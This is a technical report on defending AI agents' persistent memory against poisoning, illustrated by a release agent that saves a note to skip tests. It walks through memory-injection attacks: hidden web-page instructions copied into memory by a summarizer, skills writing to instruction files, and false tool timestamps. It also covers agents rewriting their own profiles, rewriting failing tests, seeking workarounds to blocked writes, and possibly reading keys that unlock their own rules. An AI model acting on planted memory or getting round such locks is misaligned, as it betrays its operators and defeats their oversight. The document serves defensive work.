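An agent that can write to memory can influence its own later instructions. All three programs loaded text that the agent had written to a project or user memory file into the model's input in the next session, and they loaded a note in the user-level file in every project. Deleting the memory file left another copy of the note in the session transcript. All three programs also loaded a false transcript entry as a user message when a session resumed. Protecting an agent's memory therefore requires protecting its saved sessions as well.

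These findings apply to particular versions of three programs, running one model without an interactive user. Five runs are also too few to rule out exceptions. Even when all five gave the same result, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extended down to 57%.

Installed skills can write to memory too. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill can write to instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The agent then reads the new text as standing guidance and cannot tell it apart from the user's own entries. Uninstalling the skill does not remove that text.

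Removing the edit function from a memory tool doesn't stop a skill's scripts from changing instruction and identity files, because the scripts are ordinary programs. File permissions can stop them if the scripts run under the agent's restricted account. The skill files also need to be read-only, because the harness puts every installed skill's name and description in the system prompt, even if the agent never uses the skill, and a user's original approval still applies after someone changes the skill's contents.

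### A locked rule beside writable text

Making a rule read-only doesn't restrict the text around it. Letta, for example, places all of an agent's blocks in the same prompt, so a read-only block containing the rule about tests could sit next to a writable block that undermines it.

Anthropic's memory stores have a different weakness. A rule in a read-only store is strongly protected against editing, but it reaches the model as a tool result, which is a low-ranked role, and only if the agent opens the document with its ordinary file tools. The system prompt contains only a short description of the store and any instructions the operator adds, up to 4,096 characters. The release agent's rule about tests therefore belongs in the system prompt. The longer list of required tests can go in a read-only store, with an instruction to consult it before every deployment.

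In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents see both a locked text and an editable version of it. Their 25 agents played characters, ranging from helpful to ruthless, who needed water to survive in a simulated desert. Each agent had two profiles listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One was fixed, and the other began as a copy but could change. The agent saw both whenever it chose an action.

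The agents rated each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. When an agent's ratings added up to a set threshold, it reflected on its memories and could revise its current profile. Over 40 steps, 5 of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, 2 at 80, and 1 at 150. The average first revision came at about step 19, 27 and 35, respectively.

Keeping the original in view therefore doesn't always stop an agent from rewriting the editable version. Ng and colleagues suggest that showing the two side by side may even imply that change is expected. The low numbers aren't evidence that the fixed profile restrained the agents, because a higher threshold gave them fewer chances to reflect, and between 8 and 15 of them died in each run.

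The experiment used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with one run per threshold, and it measured changes in the agents' self-descriptions, not their behavior. The two can differ, as when one character in a longer pilot revised its profile five times without ever completing a trade. Some revisions were improvements by ordinary moral standards, such as rules that ruthless characters added to protect others. For an operator, the safest course is still to avoid pairing a locked identity file with an editable one, because the agent would have two accounts of its role, and the one it wrote itself would look more up to date.

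A user can also persuade an agent to disregard text that is still in its context. In Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026), a model playing a hostile user spent up to 20 turns pressing agents to give up their identity or memories. A system prompt written to reinforce that identity and those memories helped at first, but agents often gave in as the pressure continued. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 eventually agreed that its memories hadn't come from its own past conversations.

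This is only indirect evidence about release rules. Letta wrote the principles it tested, and another model judged the results. Many of the principles also concern whether the agent sees itself as a lasting entity, which a model could reasonably dispute. Agents did better at acting consistently with their assigned identity, which is closer to what the release agent has to do.

False information can also undermine a read-only rule. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues gave agents tasks that depended on the date, including one with a temporary ban on deployments. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. If the release agent has a rule against deploying during a freeze, the harness should check the date itself.

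The same approach works for the rule about tests. If the deployment script blocks deployment until every required test has passed, a note about skipping tests can still mislead the agent but cannot cause an untested deployment. This works only if the agent cannot edit the script or the list of required tests and has no other way to deploy.

### Dividing the release agent's files

Locking every file would prevent the release agent from doing its job. To decide which files to lock, the operator can ask whether a bad edit to each one could change what the agent is allowed to do, and whether the edit would affect later sessions.

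| Access | Release agent's files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | System prompt, identity file, list of required tests, deployment script, harness settings, installed skills, session transcripts | They set the agent's limits, supply its standing instructions or record what it did |
| Approval required | AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, test code, build configuration, lasting notes about procedures or permissions | They often need legitimate changes, but a bad edit could let an untested release through |
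| Freely writable | Plan for the current release, build logs, working notes, source code on a separate branch | The agent needs to change them constantly, and someone can catch mistakes before release |

Changes to test code need approval because an agent that can rewrite a failing test can make it pass without changing the rule it checks. Session transcripts are harder to lock because the harness has to keep adding to them. The harness should run under a different account from the agent's commands, so that only the harness can write to the transcripts.

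The agent's existing memory file contains both facts and procedures, so it has to be split. "The login test failed on three of ten runs" can go into the working notes, while "skip the login test" needs approval. File permissions can't enforce this distinction because they don't depend on what the text means. The agent could still write "skip the login test" in its working notes, so the harness should keep those notes out of the system prompt and discard them after the release. Anything kept longer needs a content check before the harness saves it.

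Approval also differs between products. Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual default for interactive sessions, has a second model review actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, an operator who wants a person to decide can add an "ask" rule, which still prompts the user in auto mode. In recent versions, runs without an interactive user start in Manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it.

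When its approval setting is on and nobody is at the command line, Hermes Agent holds a memory write until someone reviews it. This suits a release agent that works overnight, because someone can review its proposed notes in the morning. In Claude Managed Agents, an operator can get a similar result with two memory stores. The agent writes proposals in one, and a person copies the good ones into the other, which the agent can only read.

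### The cost of locking

The most obvious drawback of read-only files is that the agent can lose what it learns. Suppose the release agent discovers that the staging server, where the team tries out builds, has a new address. If the agent can't save the address, it will fail at the same step next time. Saving it only in notes that the harness discards postpones the problem, so the agent needs a way to save such facts in lasting memory.

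When a memory store grows too large, Anthropic suggests attaching it as read-only and giving the agent a new one for writing. An operator could do the same every month after someone has checked the old notes. The agent would keep what it had learned, and the reviewer would only have to read the new material.

Locked rules can also become outdated. If the team deletes a test but leaves it on the required list, the agent can never meet its conditions for deployment. Someone will then probably deploy by hand or give the agent broader permissions to get the release out. If the lock regularly blocks legitimate work, the team probably won't keep it for long. The agent may also look for a workaround, as the model in Gemini CLI did when its file tool refused a write.

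The release agent therefore needs an authorized way to get a rule changed. It can describe the problem and suggest a correction in a proposals file, and a named person can decide whether to edit the locked original. The agent should not be able to read that person's credentials. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al.) found that under all three programs, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes. Developers often keep API keys in these variables, so an agent running under the release manager's account might obtain the key that unlocks its own rules.

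Editing the original also takes care. In Letta, setting a block's value through the API replaces the whole text, so a manager who sends only the corrected line deletes the other rules. If several agents share the block, the change reaches all of them, so it makes sense to test it first on a separate copy with one agent. In Claude Managed Agents, an operator shouldn't lock a store by archiving it. Archiving makes the store read-only, but it also prevents new sessions from attaching the store and can't be undone.

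An authorized change should also take effect in a new session, since some models otherwise keep pursuing the old goal.

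## Controlling what enters memory

Locking the system prompt doesn't protect the memory file, which the release agent must write to in order to remember anything about the team's servers and tests. When the agent later reads its notes, it can give them more authority than their source had, as it did with the advice to skip flaky tests.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes this cycle with two functions. Let $M_{t-1}$ be the memory left by the previous session, $x_t$ the new task, and $\tau_t$ the record of what happens in session $t$. Then

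$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

The retrieval function $\rho$ selects the stored text $c_t$ that the agent sees during the session, and the update function $U$ writes the new memory afterwards. Because $\tau_t$ includes every web page the agent opened, anyone who controls one of those pages controls part of the input to $U$, even without access to the memory. The operator can check an entry when the harness writes or retrieves it, or when the agent is about to act on it.

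### A web page that became a system instruction

In October 2025, Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the injected route on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, turned on its memory, and kept Amazon's default prompts. At the end of each session, a model summarizes the conversation. The service stores the summary, for up to a year if the developer chooses, and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions.

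In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant's reply looked normal because the instructions targeted the summarizer, which copied them into memory. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to an outside server.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock. The team had left Amazon's optional content filter off, and Amazon responded that the filter and a built-in screening prompt would stop this particular attack. One demonstration on a minimally protected agent doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. But someone who read only the first conversation would have found nothing wrong, so an operator needs to inspect what the harness stores as well as what the agent replies.

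*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about a user, and that these facts could influence their later behavior. Defenses that only added wording to the prompt worked inconsistently.

### How often planted text is stored and used

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested Hermes and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with default settings on 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent carried out an ordinary task on material that contained a planted instruction. Another model then checked whether the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the response reflected the instruction.

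| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct command to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command triggered by the user's next reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition aimed at the summarizer | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact or policy without a command | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
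| Harmful step that becomes part of a skill | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The "later effect" columns cover only cases where the agent stored the planted text. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. OpenClaw has no entry for skills because it doesn't create them from completed tasks.

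Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents use memory. Hermes saves more readily, summarizes after only 2,200 characters, and always has its memory in the system prompt, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. Because the agents differ in several ways, the experiment doesn't show how much each difference matters.

Both agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the planted text arrived in a block next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Results could differ when an agent finds the text through its own tools.

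The advice about flaky tests most resembles the false policy without a command. In these experiments, such attacks succeeded from start to finish about 27% of the time on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. A team that uses Hermes can lower its risk by replacing a general instruction to save useful information with a short list of what the agent may save. Dash and colleagues call such precise write policies the simplest first line of defense.

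### Scanning an entry before saving it

A content scan works best when the unwanted text has a recognizable form. According to NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* (2026), the company's NemoClaw software checks writes to memory against 14 patterns for secrets such as API keys. If a write matches a pattern, the software blocks it and reports the matching pattern to the agent.

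A false policy has no such form. "Flaky tests are not required for release" could appear word for word on an attacker's page or in the team's own handbook. Whether it is true depends on the team's rules, which the scanner may not have access to. Siu and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. For each of the 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, one of them found a routine situation in which a legitimate user might request the same action.

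Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection detectors on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a model with 70 billion parameters. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognizable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of the rest. The other three detectors caught between 23% and 52% of all attacks, and two of them flagged about half of the harmless texts.

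Retraining PIGuard, a much smaller detector, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the less recognizable ones from 18% to only 47%. But its detection rate for the recognizable ones fell slightly, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one text in a thousand is an attack, PromptArmor's rates imply about 15 false alarms for every attack it catches. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had a model score memories for maliciousness and tried a range of cutoffs. The cutoff that stopped every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action, while the strictest cutoff that allowed every legitimate action let 26% of the attacks through.

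A detector with access to the model's internal activations may do better. *Hidden in Memory* reports that simple classifiers trained on these activations separated injected examples from others with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Customers of commercial models usually lack this access, and it is unclear whether a plain false statement would produce the same signal.

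A scan for malice would also miss the release agent's self-written note, which contains none. A more useful scan would check the *subject* of each entry. It could hold every proposed note about tests, permissions or deployment, whoever wrote it, and let notes about server addresses through. This would catch both versions of the release agent's bad note if the scanner identified the subject correctly, though someone would still have to judge the notes it held.

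### Tags, approval and fixed fields

A provenance tag records where a memory came from, which helps the reviewer judge it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores four fields with each memory: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and a history of changes. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also has a signer, a label for the kind of data it came from, rules for retrieval and an expiry date. The harness should fill in these fields based on the channel the text arrived through, because a model can lose track of which text came from which source.

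Some designs also sign each entry cryptographically. In *SMSR* (2026), a server with a secret key $K$ computes

$$\text{tag}_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \,\|\, \text{session}_i \,\|\, \text{time}_i),$$

and the harness retrieves only entries whose tag matches their content. An outsider who writes directly to the database can't produce a valid tag without the key. But if the release agent saves the advice from the web page itself, the server will presumably sign it like any other note. *memorywire* (2026), a format for memory operations, acknowledges a similar limit: it makes malicious writes auditable but can't prevent a trusted agent from making one after an injection.

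Tags can also stop reflecting the true source. Louck calls this laundering and describes three ways it happens. The agent may summarize an untrusted page in its own words, a trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or several copies of one claim may look like agreement. His remedy for the first two is to give every derived text the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. For a tool call, that includes the arguments and any memories passed to the tool.

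Approval works only if the reviewer sees the evidence behind an entry. That evidence is the original page for the injected advice and the manager's message for "tests may be skipped". Without the manager's message, the summary may look like an accurate record of team policy.

Rejecting an entry doesn't remove the idea from the session. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* proposes an agent without write access, whose candidate memories all pass through one gate. It distinguishes a rejected entry that still gets into memory from one that stays out but reaches the agent's next round of reasoning. If a reviewer rejects the advice about flaky tests while the page is still in the agent's context, the agent could still follow that advice. After rejecting a note about deployment, the operator should start a new session before the release.

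Requiring fixed fields can keep some bad notes out of memory without anyone having to recognize them as bad. For example, the harness could record each exception with fields for the test, the release, the approver and the expiry date. "Tests may be skipped" wouldn't fit because it doesn't specify a test or a release. The harness should copy the approval from the manager's message, because an agent filling in that field could repeat the mistake the fields are meant to prevent.

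Fields can also separate claims from facts. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store that recorded third-party statements as claims made by someone. In 42 trials using 14 different probes, the store never presented a planted claim as fact. The result is encouraging, but 42 trials are too few to rule out occasional failures. The store had no added security mechanism, so a team already designing a memory format could get the same benefit with little extra work.

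### Weighing an entry when it comes back

A harness can give stored claims different weights when it retrieves them. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, assigns each claim a reliability

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content}),$$

where provenance is the trust given to the channel and content is a score for how confident the wording sounds. Hedged wording can lower the reliability of a claim, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's level. This matters because an attacker chooses the wording. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, the content score alone averaged 0.96.

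Suppose memory holds two possible values for the login test, "required" and "optional". Each new claim that it is optional multiplies the odds of "optional" by $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the trust placed in the channel that delivered the claim. At $r = 0.2$ that factor is one quarter, so repeating the claim never helps the attacker. Above 0.5 the factor exceeds 1, and enough repetitions will make "optional" the more likely value. In Singh's simulation, 50 false claims from a channel with trust 0.2 never displaced a value that four trusted claims supported, but they displaced it every time under the three simpler methods. Singh's defense failed once the channel's trust went above about 0.55.

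Under the formula, a claim with reliability below 0.5 counts as evidence against itself, so a web page correctly stating that the login test is required would lower the memory's confidence score for that claim. An attacker who knew this could plant true statements to lower confidence in them. Giving low-trust claims no weight would avoid the problem.

Low weights also discount honest sources. When true corrections came through a channel with trust 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. The release agent might ignore a genuine warning in a public bug tracker. If the false claim passed through a trusted tool without its original label, the attack succeeded every time. Singh ran these tests on synthetic data, assigned the trust levels by hand, and didn't implement the tracking needed to keep labels attached.

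The note the agent wrote itself has a legitimate source but covers too much, so weighting by source does little to limit it, and the harness should also filter by scope. If the exception record names one release, the harness can leave that record out of the context when the agent starts work on the next release.

### Checking the action

Some bad entries will get through both checks, so the harness also needs a check before any action with serious consequences. Siu and colleagues propose asking, at every step, who issued the command, whether the overall objective is authorized, whether the action serves it, and whether the information involved may be used there. If the release agent is about to deploy after skipping the login test, asking who issued the command to skip it would trace that command to a stranger's web page.

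In Louck's procedure for this kind of check, the harness identifies the part of the action that matters for security, such as the recipient of a payment, and looks for untrusted memories that support that choice. If there are none, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the harness requires either support from at least two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. Each approval works once and covers only the stated tool, value and amount.

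Louck compared this with other defenses on eight models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, either directly or after one of the three kinds of laundering.

| Defense | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each entry came from, with unclear cases trusted | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data flow within one session only | 84% | 68% |
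| Louck's check on origin | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had independent support. In a separate test, removing the option of corroboration or approval kept attacks at zero but lowered success on ordinary tasks from 96% to 77%. An unsupported request from an untrusted source always needs the user's confirmation, even when it is legitimate.

Louck designed the defense and most of the tests. The zero results and the accompanying proof both depend on the harness labeling every source correctly. The check covers only actions, so a planted note can still distort the release agent's written report to its manager.

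Louck's procedure needs some adaptation for the release agent. The harness can check a payment's recipient, but skipping a test is an omission, so the deployment command should have to list every skipped test for the harness to verify. The list isn't enough to handle the self-written note, because the note carries the agent's label and the procedure checks only for *untrusted* memories. The harness can also require a separate approval for each skipped test. The manager's permission would then be a single-use approval for one test in one release, and no later summary could extend it.

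### What the checks cost in ordinary use

Most text that an agent reads and writes is harmless, so a defense's drawbacks depend mainly on how it treats that text. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defenses on five long conversations from LoCoMo, a memory benchmark. The agent stored memories from 150 turns of each conversation and then answered a total of 255 questions about the conversations. Bhowmik ran every setup three times, without any attacks.

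| Defense | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scan for eight known injection phrases | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Block turns that didn't come from the user | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Model checks each turn before storage | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model checks each memory at retrieval | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
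| All four together | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defenses detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains as benefits, because blocking one turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards. Even two defenses that never blocked anything changed accuracy on one conversation by 6 and 9 points. The source check couldn't block anything, because the benchmark doesn't record where turns came from and the software treated them all as the user's. Its results therefore don't show that provenance checks leave accuracy unchanged.

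The retrieval filter's main drawback, which the accuracy figures don't show, is that it drops memories without good reason. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, and a review of 50 dropped memories found good reason to distrust only two. The filter judged each memory without seeing the question or the original conversation, and it did so again at every retrieval, so it could repeat the same mistake. Bhowmik suggests giving it the missing context, which would use more tokens.

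An earlier version of the study reported that this filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that about two-thirds of the loss came from running the filtered agent on a different model from the baseline. Anyone measuring a defense should run the agent on the same model with and without it.

These drawbacks may be greater for the release agent. LoCoMo consists of conversations between two people, whereas a release agent's notes are full of commands such as "restart the server before testing". A scanner could easily mistake these for injections. The study also didn't test a check on actions before the agent takes them. The main drawback of such a check is probably the time people spend approving actions.

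### When the agent repeats itself

An agent that sees the same claim in several of its notes may treat the repetition as confirmation. Suppose five agents write notes about the release rules, and each agent has a 10% chance of misreading them. The chance that all five make that mistake is 1 in 100,000 if they work independently but 1 in 10 if they all copy one agent's note, and the five notes could look identical in both cases.

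In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) propose GovMem, a rule for deciding which observations should become lasting memories. It first collects observations with similar claims, then groups those that share a prompt, tool, earlier event or other context, so that copies don't count as separate support. Next it looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies. Finally, it promotes the claim to memory, rejects it or sends it to a person. *Before It Persists* describes a similar approach, in which an observation becomes a belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing contradicts it.

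The release agent might write "tests may be skipped" in five weekly summaries, each based on the one before. A simple count would give five observations, but GovMem should trace them all to one permission for one release and not promote the general rule.

On synthetic data, 59.7% of the memories promoted by counting repetitions were unsafe to keep. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and still promoted 96% of the good ones. Qi and colleagues then had people label 120 candidate memories from their own project's records, 67 of which were safe to promote. The counts below were calculated from their reported rates.

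| Rule | Safe memories promoted | Unsafe memories promoted | Sent for review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promote every candidate | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
| GovMem's dependency rule | 30 | 1 | 83 |
| Review everything that isn't independent | 59 | 2 | 59 |

GovMem promoted only one unsafe memory but sent 83 of the 120 candidates to a person for review. The last rule in the table is simpler and almost as safe, and it promoted far more good memories with less review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat this rule. On the held-out candidates, 11.1% of GovMem's promotions were unsafe, with an interval from 0 to 37.5%.

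The results were worse on records from other coding agents. Qi and colleagues selected the 133 candidates that mattered most for their evaluation, including 72 that an earlier version of the rule had promoted and 11 that had passed an additional verification check. Two people reviewed the candidates, resolved their disagreements and judged none safe to promote automatically. The 11 "verified" candidates mostly rested on routine test output, file listings or the agent's account of its own debugging. Because the selection favored difficult cases, the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary notes, but it offers little reason to let an agent approve its own lessons.

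For the release agent, the simple rule is probably enough. A person reviews any note based on the agent's earlier notes, together with the original message or test result. The reviewer can then approve "the login test failed on three of ten runs" and reject "the login test doesn't matter", even if the agent has written both every week for a month.

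## Tracking, monitoring and undoing memory changes

Some bad notes will get past a reviewer, and some good ones will become wrong later. The release agent's operator therefore needs to see how the agent's memory has changed and be able to undo those changes. Software teams use version control to do this with code, and several agent products now apply it to memory.

### What a version history adds

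A memory file shows only its current contents, not what they replaced. A version history of the release agent's file could look like this:

| Version | Writer | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Agent, Monday | Manager's message | Adds "login test skipped once, with permission" |
| 42 | Agent, Wednesday | Build log | Adds the staging server's new address |
| 43 | Agent, Friday | Versions 41 and 42 | Replaces the first note with "tests may be skipped" |
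| 44 | Release manager, Friday | Direct edit | Adds a contact for database problems |

The history is append-only, so each change adds a row and leaves the earlier rows unchanged. Each row lists an author and a source, like the provenance tags on individual memories, and shows which words changed. The operator can restore any version. Here the operator would see that version 43 dropped the words "once, with permission".

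The history is only as reliable as the protection on its storage. In *memorywire*, the software only ever adds rows to its audit log, but anyone with write access to the database file can still change or delete them. The planned remedy is to link the rows with a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. For row $e_i$, the software would compute

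$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the previous row's fingerprint and $\|$ joins the two. Changing an old row would then change every later fingerprint. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file could recompute them all, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest one where the agent cannot write.

### ChronoMem, from a write to a rollback

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, added version control to the Agent Development Kit, Google's open-source framework for building agents. When the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the event to a log, saves a snapshot of the whole memory with a short description of the change, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. These steps form one database transaction, so a crash partway through should not leave a half-finished version. If $t_j$ is the number of the last event in version $v_j$, the snapshot is

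$$S(v_j) = \mathrm{snap}(\langle e_1, \ldots, e_{t_j} \rangle).$$

Saving complete snapshots takes more storage than saving only the changes, but it makes restoring a version faster.

Suppose the operator rolls the release agent back to version 42. ChronoMem restores the memory from that snapshot, points HEAD at version 42 and deletes versions 43 and 44. All later reads go through HEAD, so the agent should see the original note about the login test and not "tests may be skipped". The agent also loses the harmless database contact from version 44, which someone has to add again. An operator who wants to investigate the cause should export versions 43 and 44 before rolling back.

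If the agent searches its memory through a separate index, ChronoMem tries to update that index after the rollback, but the update can fail. The bad note could then remain in the search results even though the snapshot is clean, so the operator should search for the note after every rollback.

A user can also request a rollback in ordinary language, such as "go back to before the test rule changed". ChronoMem searches the version descriptions by keyword and by meaning, merges the two rankings and has another model reorder the best candidates. On LoCoMo, a conversation benchmark, its first choice was right for 20.5% of requests, and the right version was in its top five for 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, another memory benchmark, its first choice was right 33.4% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 39.4% according to its text. ChronoMem did better than the simpler search methods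 in the comparison, but it is too unreliable for restoring a release agent's rules. The search can suggest candidates, but the operator should read the differences and then choose a version by number.

Su and colleagues also tested how models behaved after a rollback. They fed the system a whole conversation, rolled back its memory, and asked questions it should answer as if the later part had never happened. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The LoCoMo column shows F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other column shows accuracy.

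| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history, with an instruction to ignore the later part | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Search for relevant memories, without a rollback | 27.1% | 34.2% |
| ChronoMem | 38.5% | 55.1% |

Two other small models gave the same ranking. The scores include cases where ChronoMem chose the wrong version, so they probably understate how well a rollback works when the operator supplies the version number. The scores support the main claim that removing later text works better than telling a model to ignore it. However, the tests measured answers and summaries, not actions, and did not include many users writing at once. ChronoMem also does not undo what an agent has done outside its memory.

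### Versioned memory in products

In Claude Managed Agents, every change to a memory document creates a new version that later edits don't alter. Anthropic attributes each of the agent's changes to the session that made it, so an operator who finds a bad note can go to that session and see what the agent was reading. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists API calls for listing, retrieving and redacting versions, but none for restoring one. According to i-SCOOP, the operator restores a document by fetching the old version and writing its text back. This adds another version to the history, so the bad version stays available for investigation.

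i-SCOOP also reports that Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and the most recent ones for longer. A note that causes trouble only at a quarterly release could outlast the history that explains it, so the operator should export the history regularly. Versions also cover one document at a time. Returning the whole store to Wednesday's state means finding and restoring every document that has changed since then.

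An edit through the API can include a hash of the text the editor last read, and the service rejects the edit if the document has changed since. This prevents a manager's correction from overwriting a note the agent saved a moment earlier. Redaction needs tighter control because it removes content from the history. It is useful when an agent has saved a password, but it could also erase the evidence of a bad edit, so the agent should not be able to redact.

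Letta's *MemFS* describes memory as a repository in Git, the version control system most software teams use. The repository belongs to the agent, and every edit is recorded as a commit. It includes persona.md, the agent's identity file, so an operator can restore identity and memory to the same date. The agent edits these files with ordinary file tools, so anyone relying on Letta's read-only setting for memory blocks should check that it also protects persona.md. Letta hosts a copy of the repository for agents backed up to its cloud, but owners of local-only agents have to make their own backups.

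Letta also lets several sub-agents edit separate working copies of the memory and merge the results through Git. Git reports a conflict when two edits change the same lines, but it doesn't compare meanings. If one sub-agent writes "never skip the login test" in one file and another writes "tests may be skipped" in a second file, Git can merge both edits without a warning.

GitHub's *Repo Memory* describes a similar design with signed commits and optional limits on the number of files, their size and the size of each change. Such limits can stop an agent from replacing its whole memory at once, but a harmful edit as short as "tests may be skipped" would fit within them. GitHub also suggests branch protection. Without it, Git normally lets anyone with enough access rewrite a branch's history. In Lyzr's *Memory System*, each write is also a commit that an operator can compare or revert with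 standard Git commands.

"Rollback" means different things in different products. Su and colleagues note that Google's Vertex AI restores one memory at a time from a revision number. The rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores one session but leaves user-level data and outside systems unchanged. An operator should find out before an incident which kind a product offers, since a session rewind would leave the release agent's saved note in place.

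### Following a bad entry through to its repair

Another way to repair memory is to ask the agent to clean it up. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the end of an experiment that followed bad entries from the time they were stored, through their consequences, to their repair. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the date and pays an invoice into an obsolete account in July. The note the release agent wrote for itself fails in much the same way, because it leaves out the limit on the manager's permission.

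The benchmark has 310 cases and seven checkpoints. Three of the checkpoints cover the later task (retrieval, adoption and an outside consequence), and two cover repair. The later task and the repair each start from their own copy of the same poisoned memory, so neither affects the other.

| Stage | Average rate | Share of |
|---|---:|---|
| The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% | All cases |
| The bad content is in memory | 84.2% | All cases |
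| The agent retrieves it during a later task | 76.1% | All cases |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% | All cases |
| The full attack ends in a recorded outside consequence | 50.3% | All cases |
| Repair removes the bad content | 86.3% | Poisoned cases |
| Repair keeps the good memories | 62.5% | Poisoned cases |
| Repair does both | 56.1% | Poisoned cases |

The largest drop during the attack comes between retrieval and adoption, which suggests that models reject some bad memories when they read them. During repair, the agents were much better at removing bad content than at keeping the rest. With a version history, the operator can compare memory before and after the repair and restore anything the agent shouldn't have deleted.

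Chen and colleagues tested the OpenClaw and Hermes harnesses with three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). Each harness used its own memory or one of three add-on systems, giving 24 configurations. The add-on systems were Mem0, which searches stored text by meaning; Mem0-Graph, which also links entries about the same people or things; and A-MEM, which stores linked notes with keywords. The figures below average the reported rates over the three models.

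| Memory system | Attack completed, OpenClaw | Attack completed, Hermes | Repaired, OpenClaw | Repaired, Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The harness's own | 52% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 57% | 62% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 55% | 60% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 48% | 90% | 31% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst repair rate, depending on the harness, so a team choosing a memory system for its release agent needs to test each candidate with the harness and model the agent will use.

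The storage rates don't show how often ordinary browsing poisons memory. In the case the paper works through in full, the task tells the agent to save the planted exception. This may explain why OpenClaw stored so much more here than in the poisoning tests by Dash and colleagues. Each configuration ran each case only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models under test, judged most checkpoints, although it agreed with human labels about 91% of the time.

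The cleanup prompt was a general security check that didn't identify the bad entry, so the agents had to find it themselves. Deleting the entry seems to work well once someone has found it. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing a planted entry restored the clean answer for most of the responses it had corrupted.

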